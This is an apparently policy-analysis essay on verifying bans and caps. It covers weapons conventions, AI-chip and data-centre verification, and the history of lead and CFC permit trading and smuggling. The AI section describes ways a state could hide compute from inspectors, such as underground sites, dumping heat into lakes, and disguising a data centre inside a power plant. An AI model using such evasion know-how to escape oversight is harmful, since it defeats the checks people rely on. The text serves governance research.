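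Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. International inspectors verified their destruction, which finished in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. The inspectors were less successful with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators for the United Nations and the convention's inspection body concluded that its government used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. They also found that Syrian forces had used chlorine, which is legal to own and common in water treatment. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

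The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992. Other governments had known about the outbreak for more than a decade, but without access to the site they could not prove that it came from illegal weapons work. A scientist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments a much clearer picture of the Soviet biological weapons programme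 than they had obtained from outside.

The contrast between the two conventions supports inspections, but inspections would probably do less to control biological weapons than the contrast suggests. A state can destroy its stock of a pathogen, keep a small vial and grow more in days or weeks, so inspectors would learn little from counting its stock on the day of a visit. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the biological convention, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose defence and commercial secrets.

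Inspectors can measure nuclear materials accurately, but when production is lawful, measurement error can still hide material diverted to weapons. Suppose a civilian plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the total to within 1 per cent. That leaves an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for one bomb. If separating plutonium were illegal everywhere, inspectors would only have to show that the plant was operating to prove a violation.

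### When states have their own reasons to comply

Verification matters less if each state would lose by cheating. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that this can happen when states know where a catastrophic threshold lies and the benefit of avoiding it is very high, because the threat of catastrophe then deters cheating. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) and found that groups were almost certain to cooperate if they knew the threshold, even when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold was.

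Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the amount of uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Ten groups of 10 players took part at each level of uncertainty. Each player could buy chips that represented cuts in emissions, up to 10 at €0.10 each and 10 at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Players could announce proposals and pledges first, but these were not binding.

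With a threshold of exactly 150, each player's equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the others bought their shares, a player who cheated by leaving out the expensive chips would save €5 but lose €15 in the catastrophe. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, however, one more chip in that range reduced the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment, so a €1 chip was a bad purchase for the buyer even though it was worth €2 to the group.

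| Possible threshold | Approximate value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The value of a chip falls below its price when the range is wider than about 16. In their working paper *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line and found that behaviour was very sensitive to uncertainty around it. But most groups with a range of 145 to 155 failed, even though that range is narrow enough to be on the favourable side of the line.

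Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could rescue cooperation after a bad start. They put 240 people into groups of six, with 10 groups for each condition, and gave each person $40. Over 10 rounds, the players decided how much to pay into a shared fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, they lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

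In round six, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed. A range of $108 to $132 increased cooperation and reduced the probability of catastrophe, although not reliably. A range of $84 to $156 was too wide to help.

These results favour a cap just below a danger point that scientists can locate precisely, because each state would then have a strong reason of its own to stay within the cap. They do not show that a ban would have the same effect. A treaty can set a clear limit of zero even when nobody knows how much activity would cause a disaster. A state may then still expect to gain from a small violation, so the other states need a way to detect it. The players also risked only a few euros or dollars, and no group included rivals who feared defeat more than the shared catastrophe.

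### Finding AI hardware

States do not yet verify any limit on advanced AI. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement. Most research on verification focuses on chips, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones.

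In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task into three parts. Inspectors must track new chips from the factory, find existing chips that a state has hidden, and make sure that chips in monitored buildings are not used for anything forbidden. They think tracking new chips is technically feasible today. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need, and one makes the essential lithography machines. If tracking failed, states could stop production at these few factories.

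Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners have about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and various known and unknown owners have the rest. Investigators could probably trace many more, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had matched only about 15 per cent of the total to specific large data centres.

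Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. In one test, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate rests on this single open study and intelligence agencies may do better.

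The size of site that inspectors must find depends on the treaty's limit. Proposed treaties would prohibit training runs above levels that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the training times are roughly:

| H100-equivalent chips at the site | What an outside observer might notice | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
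|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

If developers could not combine smaller sites, a limit of 10^27 would therefore require inspectors to find only the very largest ones. A limit of 10^24 would require them to find sites that satellites cannot distinguish from ordinary buildings. If states lowered the limit as algorithms improved, inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to train one model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

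A state could also hide a large site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that it might build underground, pump the heat into a lake or put the data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. They propose combining satellite images with customs records, bank records, electricity data and whistleblower reports, so that a state would have to evade several methods at once. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal.

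### Checking what the chips do

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether it is training a forbidden model, running a permitted one or forecasting the weather. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to find out. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as electricity use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

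Inspectors could combine repeat calculations with a sensor that measures a data centre's electricity use. A developer would declare what its chips had done and keep records of the work. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of it on computers that both states trusted and see whether the results matched. They would then compare the declared work with the sensor's readings to see whether the developer had left anything out.

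The methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new equipment, but a government might evade them by using only a few loyal employees. In a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Each method that worked would be a separate check, so a state would have to defeat all of them to be confident of escaping detection. The methods in the paper are meant to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months and would not detect small projects.

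Researchers are still developing the verification equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that enters and leaves a computer cluster at the cluster's connection to the outside world. This could help inspectors check a developer's account of what a known data centre has done, but it does not address undeclared chips.

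Rules on how people use a model are also difficult to verify because the evidence may contain private conversations, trade secrets or military plans. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that some recent chips can already run a test on a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. It describes this protection as unlikely to withstand every attack by a state. Another option is a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together.

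Estimates of how long all this would take vary greatly:

- Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but probably could after a few years of intense work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years of serious effort.
- The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that states could already verify some facts, such as the amount and location of compute, now or in the near future. It says sophisticated methods inside chips would take a few years to develop and install.
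- Experts consulted on hardware methods that rival states could trust gave the board answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

The optimistic estimates also assume that governments will pay for the work and let rivals install equipment in their data centres. Even the United States and Russia, after decades of inspecting each other's nuclear forces, never resumed New START inspections after the pandemic.

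### What each rule would ask of inspectors

For AI, a limit of zero is the easiest to verify only if it applies to the chips themselves. If states banned all advanced AI chips, finding one would prove a violation, but such a ban would end many uses that most governments want to keep. A ban on all AI training would be far harder to check, because anyone can train a small model on an ordinary computer. Proposals for a training ban therefore set a threshold, as the INF Treaty did for missile range.

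| Rule | What inspectors must know |
|---|---|
| No advanced AI chips | Whether any exist |
| No large training runs, but other uses allowed | What each large group of chips is doing, and how much computing belongs to each run |
| A yearly limit on each state's compute | The total computing at every site in the state |
| A yearly limit that states can trade | That total for every participating state, and which state holds each permit |

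A ban on large training runs lets inspectors ignore small sites, but they must tell training from ordinary use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests restricting how quickly chips can exchange data, since large-scale training usually needs faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still could not tell the difference, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. A ban is easier to verify in this case because no computing is allowed, so an inspector who finds a supposedly idle data centre drawing 10 megawatts does not need to know what it is computing.

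Under a yearly limit on all compute, inspectors would not need to distinguish training from other uses, but they would have to measure everything, including millions of harmless requests, and small errors would add up. If a state had a limit of 10^28 operations and inspectors could measure its total to within 5 per cent, the state could hide 5 × 10^26 operations, enough for 50 training runs of 10^25 operations each. Under a ban on runs of that size, each of the 50 would be a separate violation, so inspectors would have 50 chances to find proof.

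Trading would make the same errors more valuable to a cheater. Suppose 10 states each have permits for 100 units, and inspectors can detect only discrepancies larger than 5 units. A state that needs only 100 units gains nothing by cheating if it can't trade, but with trade it can use 100 units, report 95 and sell the other 5 permits. If all 10 did this and the buyers used the permits, the world total would rise from 1,000 units to 1,050, although every state's accounts would appear to balance.

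The buyer's rivals would also have to trust the seller's inspectors. If China bought permits from a third country, the United States would need to know both what China had done with the permits and whether the third country had reduced its computing. States could delay each sale until inspectors had confirmed that the seller's chips were idle. Permits tied to particular data centres would make this check easier, since the seller could switch off a whole building and let inspectors watch the power supply.

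## What happened where hazardous substances were traded and then banned?

Lead in American petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer are the best-known hazards that governments first limited with tradable rights and later banned. In both cases, most of the decline came before the ban took effect. Trading made the decline cheaper, but stricter limits and substitutes caused most of it. Later schemes for refrigerant gases had more trouble, as factories produced extra waste gas to earn credits and smugglers undercut firms that held permits.

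### Lead credits for refineries

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. Lead can damage children's brains and raise adults' blood pressure. It also ruins catalytic converters, which new American cars needed from the 1975 model year, so those cars had to use unleaded petrol.

From November 1982, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited most refineries to a quarterly average of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, explain that a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more. The two agreed a price and reported the trade to EPA in their quarterly reports. An earlier American scheme had required officials to approve each trade in advance. Schmalensee and Stavins (2015), in *Lessons Learned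 from Three Decades of Experience with Cap-and-Trade*, think that dropping this requirement was an important reason for the success of lead trading.

In 1985 EPA also let refineries save, or "bank", unused rights to use lead. *Vehicle Emissions* (1986), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, gives an example. A refinery that made 100,000 gallons of leaded petrol under the limit of 1.10 grams per gallon could use 110,000 grams of lead. If it used only 100,000, it could bank the other 10,000. In the next quarter the limit fell to 0.50 grams. If the refinery then made 50,000 gallons, it could use 35,000 grams, which is the 25,000 normally allowed plus the 10,000 it had banked.

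| From | Limit in leaded petrol (grams per gallon) | What refineries could trade |
|---|---|---|
| November 1982 | 1.10 | Rights for the same quarter |
| January 1985 | 1.10 | Rights for the same quarter and banked rights |
| July 1985 | 0.50 | Rights for the same quarter and banked rights |
| January 1986 | 0.10 | Banked rights only |
| January 1988 | 0.10 | Nothing |
| January 1996 | Banned in road vehicles | Nothing |

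EPA limited the lead in each gallon of petrol but did not cap the total, so a refinery that made more leaded petrol received more rights. The total still fell, because the limit became much stricter and drivers were replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel.

### How much did lead trading achieve?

The first effect of trading was to make it politically easier to tighten the lead rules. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing them, partly because small refineries were struggling to comply. New evidence that lead harmed health made this hard to defend, and several large refiners that had already invested in other ways of raising octane wanted the rules to stay. Trading let the administration tighten the limit while offering small refineries an alternative to expensive new equipment. *Leading the Charge*, a study of the politics of the scheme, argues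 that the savings from trading mattered most because they made agreement on the tighter limit possible.

The size of the savings is uncertain because EPA did not collect comprehensive price data. In 1985 it predicted that banking would save refiners $173–226 million, or 16–20 per cent of the cost of meeting the 0.10-gram limit. For the higher figure, EPA assumed that refineries would bank 9.1 billion grams. They banked 10.6 billion, so the actual saving was probably larger. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute a saving of about 20 per cent to the trading programme, but according to Newell and Rogers, EPA never estimated the gain from trade between refineries.

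The two papers also give different figures for how much lead was traded, although both cite the same 1989 article. Newell and Rogers report that traded rights grew from about 7 per cent of all lead in the third quarter of 1983 to more than 50 per cent by the middle of 1987. Schmalensee and Stavins put the figure above 60 per cent in every year. By either account, refineries were trading heavily by the end, presumably because it saved them money. Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, also found evidence that trading encouraged refineries to install new equipment where it was most worthwhile.

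Trading explains only a small part of the fall in lead. Newell and Rogers report that regulation accounted for about 36 per cent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The rest came mainly from drivers replacing older cars. The 36 per cent includes reductions from limits that EPA imposed before trading began. A strict limit without trading would also have reduced lead, but at a higher cost.

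### False lead rights

A refinery could create false rights by understating the lead it used or overstating the petrol it made. EPA could compare a refinery's lead purchases with the suppliers' sales, but it had no good way to check how much petrol the refinery made. The Department of Energy had production figures for individual refineries but would not share them because they were confidential. Employees at one company overstated production for a year, during which the company used about 300 million grams more lead than the limit allowed. EPA learned of this from the company itself. The fraud took place before banking began, but the excess lead equalled almost 3 per cent of all the rights that refineries later banked.

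GAO examined 374 reports from the second quarter of 1985 and found errors in 132. Most of these errors would not have created any rights, but those in 53 reports would have created about 5 million grams of false rights. Refineries banked 5 billion grams that quarter. However, a refinery could sell false rights before EPA noticed the mistake. One refinery kept using the 1.10-gram limit in its calculations after it had dropped to 0.50 grams, and sold some of the resulting rights. When EPA corrected the figures, the refinery's account was 428,000 grams short, and the buyer had to be told not to use the rights it had bought.

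The market also attracted firms that EPA had not expected, which mixed alcohol into petrol and sold the lead rights this created. For example, a service station could buy 1,000 gallons of petrol containing 1,100 grams of lead and add 100 gallons of alcohol. The limit of 1.10 grams per gallon allowed 1,210 grams in the resulting 1,100 gallons, so the station could sell rights to 110 grams. EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but by the start of 1985, 300 of these blenders were reporting trades, and their number doubled within a year. Their reports were full of mistakes, and some firms may have disappeared before anyone detected their violations. Newell and Rogers think EPA could have avoided much of this trouble by fixing the number of rights in advance or admitting only traditional refiners, though they add that blending may have been a cheap way to reduce the lead content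 of fuel.

EPA was slow to enforce the rules. By June 1986 it had identified 25 possible violations of the banking rules but had acted on none, because it was still drafting an enforcement policy, and the scheme had only 18 months left to run. Up to the end of 1986, EPA issued 71 notices for lead violations of all kinds and proposed $17.8 million in penalties. In 1987, after it had begun auditing suspect refineries, it issued only 17 notices but proposed more than $54 million in penalties. Violations became less common as audits increased, which suggests that the audits helped, although the approaching end of the scheme may also have had an effect.

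### The last 1 per cent

After 1987 each refinery had to meet the 0.10-gram limit on its own. Leaded petrol for road vehicles remained legal for another eight years, but little was still sold by the time of the ban. According to EPA (1996), leaded fuel made up 0.6 per cent of petrol sales in 1995 and contained less than 2,000 tons of lead, compared with about 200,000 tons in 1973. The ban exempted fuel for aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats.

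EPA had grounds for acting sooner. In 1985 it estimated that a ban in 1988 would cost refiners an extra $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million. It waited because it feared that some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves. Once the ban was in force, EPA dropped some of the record-keeping and reporting rules for refiners, because refiners no longer had to calculate an average.

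### Falling limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave each member country a limit on production and another on consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Countries weight each chemical by its ozone depletion potential. The original treaty required rich countries to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the century. As substitutes became available, members tightened the schedule. Rich countries had to stop producing halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, with a few exceptions, such as CFCs for asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010.

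A country could transfer part of its production limit to another country. If one country could produce 100 tonnes and another 60, the first could transfer 20 tonnes, leaving each with a limit of 80. Their combined production still could not exceed 160 tonnes. Both governments had to notify the treaty's secretariat. These transfers let companies close small, inefficient factories and concentrate production in the remaining ones, but they did not reduce the total amount countries could produce.

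Some governments also allowed trading at home. The United States gave CFC producers and importers tradable allowances based on how much they produced or imported in 1986. In 1990 it added a tax, which started at $1.37 per pound of CFC-11 and reached $5.35 by 1995. The tax makes it hard to tell how much American trading achieved, because it gave firms a reason to cut production even when they had allowances to spare. Some industries found substitutes quickly. Electronics manufacturers, for example, found ways to clean circuit boards with water-based products or to solder them so that they needed no cleaning.

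National limits would have achieved much less if factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. Members therefore stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Developing countries that joined could also apply to a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover their extra costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

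Developing countries had a later deadline and could still make CFCs legally after 1996. Smugglers sold some of them in rich countries, often by describing new gas as recycled. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that every country should license its imports and exports of CFCs.

### New CFC-11 after the ban

By 2010 the ban on making CFCs covered almost every use in every country. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimate that CFC-11 emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s and averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012. Emissions continued because old insulating foam still contained more than a million tonnes of CFC-11, which leaked out slowly. This leakage was legal, so detecting CFC-11 at a monitoring station was not enough to show a violation.

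The first sign of new CFC-11 production was a slower decline in the gas's atmospheric concentration. The concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Either somebody was releasing more CFC-11, or the upper atmosphere was destroying less of it. Montzka and colleagues suspected new emissions for two reasons. The difference in concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most industry is, and the southern hemisphere had grown by 50 per cent. And after 2012, the concentration at Mauna Loa in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia.

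A simple model of the atmosphere implied that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. More detailed models showed that changes in air circulation could account for up to half of this increase. Old foam was an unlikely source of the rest, because demolishing buildings that contained it should have raised emissions in rich countries first, and American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making the gas and not reporting it.

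In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and these spikes grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia recorded nothing similar. The researchers combined these measurements with models of the wind and estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Nature Asia reports that most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, eastern China accounted for about 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Researchers could not locate the rest, partly because many parts of the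 world had no station nearby.

Air measurements could not identify the factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, investigated on the ground and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam manufacturers in 2018, as its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes. One possible motive is that a shrinking quota had raised the price of the legal substitute. The Conversation (2019) reports that Chinese authorities had closed some illegal production facilities. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes, and emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level.

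Trading played no part in this violation or its discovery. The ban helped because no government could claim that the new production was within its quota. But it took about six years to establish that new production existed, because the extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions were mixed with 54,000 tonnes of lawful emissions.

### Credits for destroying a waste gas

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. It does not damage the ozone layer, but a tonne of it warms the climate about as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a factory in a developing country could earn credits by burning its HFC-23 instead of releasing it. Companies in rich countries bought the credits and used them to cover their own emissions. Environmental Investigation Agency (2010) counted 19 HFC-23 projects among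 the more than 2,000 in the mechanism, and these 19 had earned 51 per cent of all its credits.

River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce* values the credits at about $140,000 for each tonne of HFC-23, or 70 times the cost of burning it. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and produces 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. Burning the waste costs $600,000 and earns $42 million in credits. Adjusting the process to halve the waste would lose the factory about $21 million a year. The factory would also gain from making refrigerant that nobody wanted, because each extra tonne would earn another $4,200 in credits.

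Emissions rise when a factory makes HFC-23 just to earn credits for destroying it. If 150 of the 300 tonnes exist only because of the credits, burning them only returns emissions to what they would have been without the scheme. But the factory still receives 1.76 million credits for those 150 tonnes, and the buyers can emit an extra 1.76 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Officials foresaw some of this, so the rules limited both the amount of refrigerant and the proportion of waste that could earn credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used project data to test whether the limits worked. Factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it, and their refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. Old equipment is unlikely to explain the difference, because the study compared the same factories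 at different times. The effect on the climate is less certain, because the rules also denied credits for some gas that factories did destroy. Across all the projects, these uncredited reductions may have roughly offset the false reductions that earned credits.

Schneider proposed giving credits for only a small, fixed proportion of waste. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, doubted that the mechanism's board could hold to such a rule. Once a factory is producing HFC-23, it burns the gas if the board issues credits and releases it if the board refuses. A board that cares about the climate will therefore issue the credits. The factory's owner knows this and starts production, even if the board has said it will refuse. If the board could not make its refusals believable, Calel suggested paying for the gas to be destroyed directly through an international fund.

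The European Union, the largest buyer of HFC-23 credits, stopped accepting them in 2013. This removed factories' incentive to produce the waste gas, but also their incentive to burn it. In 2016, India ordered its factories to burn the gas at their own expense. If burning costs $2,000 a tonne and the waste is 3 per cent of output, this adds about $60 to the cost of a tonne of refrigerant. Atmospheric measurements showed that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record of almost 16,000 tonnes in 2018, although China and India had reported destroying nearly all of theirs.

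*The Carbon Policy Toolkit* (2022) concludes that the mechanism's credits worked mainly as loopholes. The problem was that sellers were paid for reductions from a level they could influence. Under a fixed cap, by contrast, a factory that makes more waste needs more permits. Giving laboratories tradable credits for cancelling dangerous experiments would create the same problem, because they could propose experiments just to cancel them.

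### Smuggled refrigerants

HFCs replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but they warm the climate, so in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce them. The European Union had already set annual HFC quotas in 2015, and established companies could transfer theirs to others. A 2024 regulation lowers these quotas to zero by 2050, so the EU is moving from a permit system to a ban.

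The EU's legal limit on HFCs dropped in 2018 from 93 to 63 per cent of its starting level, or by about 55 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The prices of some common HFCs rose several times over, while the same gases remained cheap outside the EU. Smugglers brought the gases across the border in disposable cylinders, which are illegal in the EU, or declared them as something else. A campaign group estimated that illegal imports that year were equivalent to about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The chemical industry, whose members lose sales to smugglers, put the figure as high as 34 million. On these estimates, illegal imports would have cancelled between 30 and 60 per cent of the year's cut.

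The 2024 regulation requires member states to set the maximum fine at no less than five times the market value of the gas. If smugglers buy the gas at half the European price and lose any shipment that officials find, a fine of five times the market value makes smuggling unprofitable once officials catch more than one shipment in 12. Courts can impose smaller fines, and officials would then have to catch a larger share of shipments.

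In the United States, a 2020 law requires an 85 per cent reduction in HFCs by 2036. Companies have needed allowances to produce or import them since 2022. They can trade allowances, but the seller gives up an extra 5 per cent each time, so every trade slightly lowers the total. American officials reported stopping illegal shipments in 2022 equivalent to about 889,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or around 0.3 per cent of that year's import and production allowances. This figure leaves out shipments that officials missed, so it is not comparable with the European estimates. In 2024 federal prosecutors brought the first criminal charges under the law, against a man from San Diego accused of smuggling refrigerants from Mexico and selling them online.

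The price rise that encouraged smuggling also led many European manufacturers and supermarkets to switch to other refrigerants, which was the purpose of the quotas. The falling limit, rather than trading, raised the price, since an equally tight limit without trading would also have made HFCs scarce. Trading can reduce the temptation to smuggle by moving permits to the firms that need them most. But it also helps smugglers look legitimate, because customs officers must check whether an importer holds enough quota before they know that a shipment is illegal.

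### Gradual harm and sudden disaster

Regulators had time to correct their mistakes in all of these cases. The atmosphere contained roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, so an extra 13,000 tonnes a year added about a quarter of 1 per cent. Associated Press (2018) reported that natural processes removed about 2 per cent of the gas each year, so the concentration kept falling despite the violation. Montzka said in NOAA's *Emissions of an ozone destroying chemical are rising again* that the damage to the ozone layer should be minor if the source was found and controlled soon. By contrast, a hidden project with a 1 per cent annual chance of causing a catastrophe would have had about a 6 per cent chance of doing so in the six years it took to notice the extra CFC-11.

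The harm from these substances was also visible before it became extreme. Doctors could measure lead in children's blood, and scientists could measure chlorine in the upper atmosphere, so governments could see whether a limit was working and tighten it if it was not. A laboratory that takes a small risk of starting a pandemic causes no measurable harm until it starts one. Its neighbours cannot detect that risk in the air the way the Gosan station detected CFC-11, and regulators would have no measurements to show that they had set the limit too high.

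Both bans also came late, after affordable substitutes had replaced most of the substance. If a technology is dangerous because of the same properties that make it useful, a ban would have to stop people who have no good alternative. Foam manufacturers broke the CFC-11 ban to use a cheaper ingredient, and the rewards for breaking a ban on a valuable technology could be far larger.

The evidence of cheating is easier to apply to catastrophic risks than the evidence of success. Refinery employees made up production figures, factories made waste to earn credits and smugglers undercut quota holders, all in response to a price. Permits for a more dangerous activity would have a price too. The gradual decline in lead and CFCs depended on conditions that would be missing in a single irreversible disaster, above all the chance to discover and stop a violation before it did much harm.

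## Does selling permits weaken opposition to a dangerous activity?

Some philosophers fear that putting a price on pollution makes it seem acceptable. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. There is better evidence of a political effect in the history of permit markets. Firms that own valuable permits resist losing them, and governments often issue too many to begin with.

### A fine or a fee

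In December 1997 the philosopher Michael Sandel argued in the New York Times against letting countries buy and sell emission rights under the Kyoto Protocol. His argument depends on the difference between a fine, which condemns an act, and a fee, which is only a price. *Cashing in on climate change* (Page, 2011) quotes his example of a wealthy hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and treats the $100 fine as a dumping charge. Sandel feared that tradable permits would encourage countries to think of their emissions in the same way.

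The political theorist Robert Goodin compared pollution permits to the pardons that the medieval church sold to sinners. Kim (2023), in *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?*, summarises several of his arguments. One is that the government may be selling a right it does not own. Another is that a good reason, such as saving lives, can justify damage that a payment cannot.

These arguments seem stronger when the danger is a catastrophe. A virus that escaped from one laboratory could kill people in every country, but only one government would sell the permit. People abroad would have no vote on the sale and receive none of the money. So8res's "apocalypse insurance" was meant to deal with the lack of payment.

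Goodin's point about reasons is an objection to selling permission, but it does not require a ban. A government could approve an experiment because it might lead to a vaccine, charge nothing for the approval and forbid the laboratory to transfer it. The case-by-case reviews that American officials introduced for dangerous virus research in 2017 were close to this.

### Is catastrophic risk more like litter or carbon?

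In *Carbon trading*, Caney and Hepburn examine objections that emissions trading is unethical, unjust or ineffective. They conclude that only the objections about distribution succeed, and that these call for reforming carbon markets rather than abolishing them.

Page also defends a reformed market. He replies to Sandel that emissions differ from litter. Every piece of litter is a wrong, so people want as little of it as possible, but people cannot live without causing some emissions, so society has to look for the best amount. On this view, no one's emissions are wrong considered separately from everyone else's, and the important questions are whether the cap is strict and the allocation fair. Page adds that a permit gives its holder limited access to the atmosphere, not ownership of it, and that regulators can suspend this access.

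Sandel has since accepted part of this reply. He now says that emitting carbon dioxide is objectionable only in excess, though he still worries that rich countries will buy their way out of a shared sacrifice. He contrasts carbon offsets with the infidelity "offsets" offered by a satirical website, which let an unfaithful person pay a stranger to be faithful. The stranger's fidelity does nothing for the betrayed partner, whereas cutting a tonne of emissions anywhere helps the climate.

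Page's reply is weaker for catastrophic risks because a single experiment might cause a disaster, whereas one factory's tonne of carbon dioxide cannot. A laboratory therefore cannot claim that restraint by others makes its project harmless. The reply is also weaker because no one needs to make a flu virus more transmissible in order to live.

Still, imposing a small chance of death on other people is not always wrong, or driving would be wrong. A one in a million chance of killing everyone adds roughly as much to each person's risk as a car journey of 100 to 200 miles. But a million such journeys would kill about one person, while the permitted activity has a small chance of killing everyone, and most of the profit may go to the permit holder. A government could defend selling such permits if it could show that the total risk was tiny and that the people at risk shared the benefits, but its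 estimates would rarely be good enough to show that the risk was tiny.

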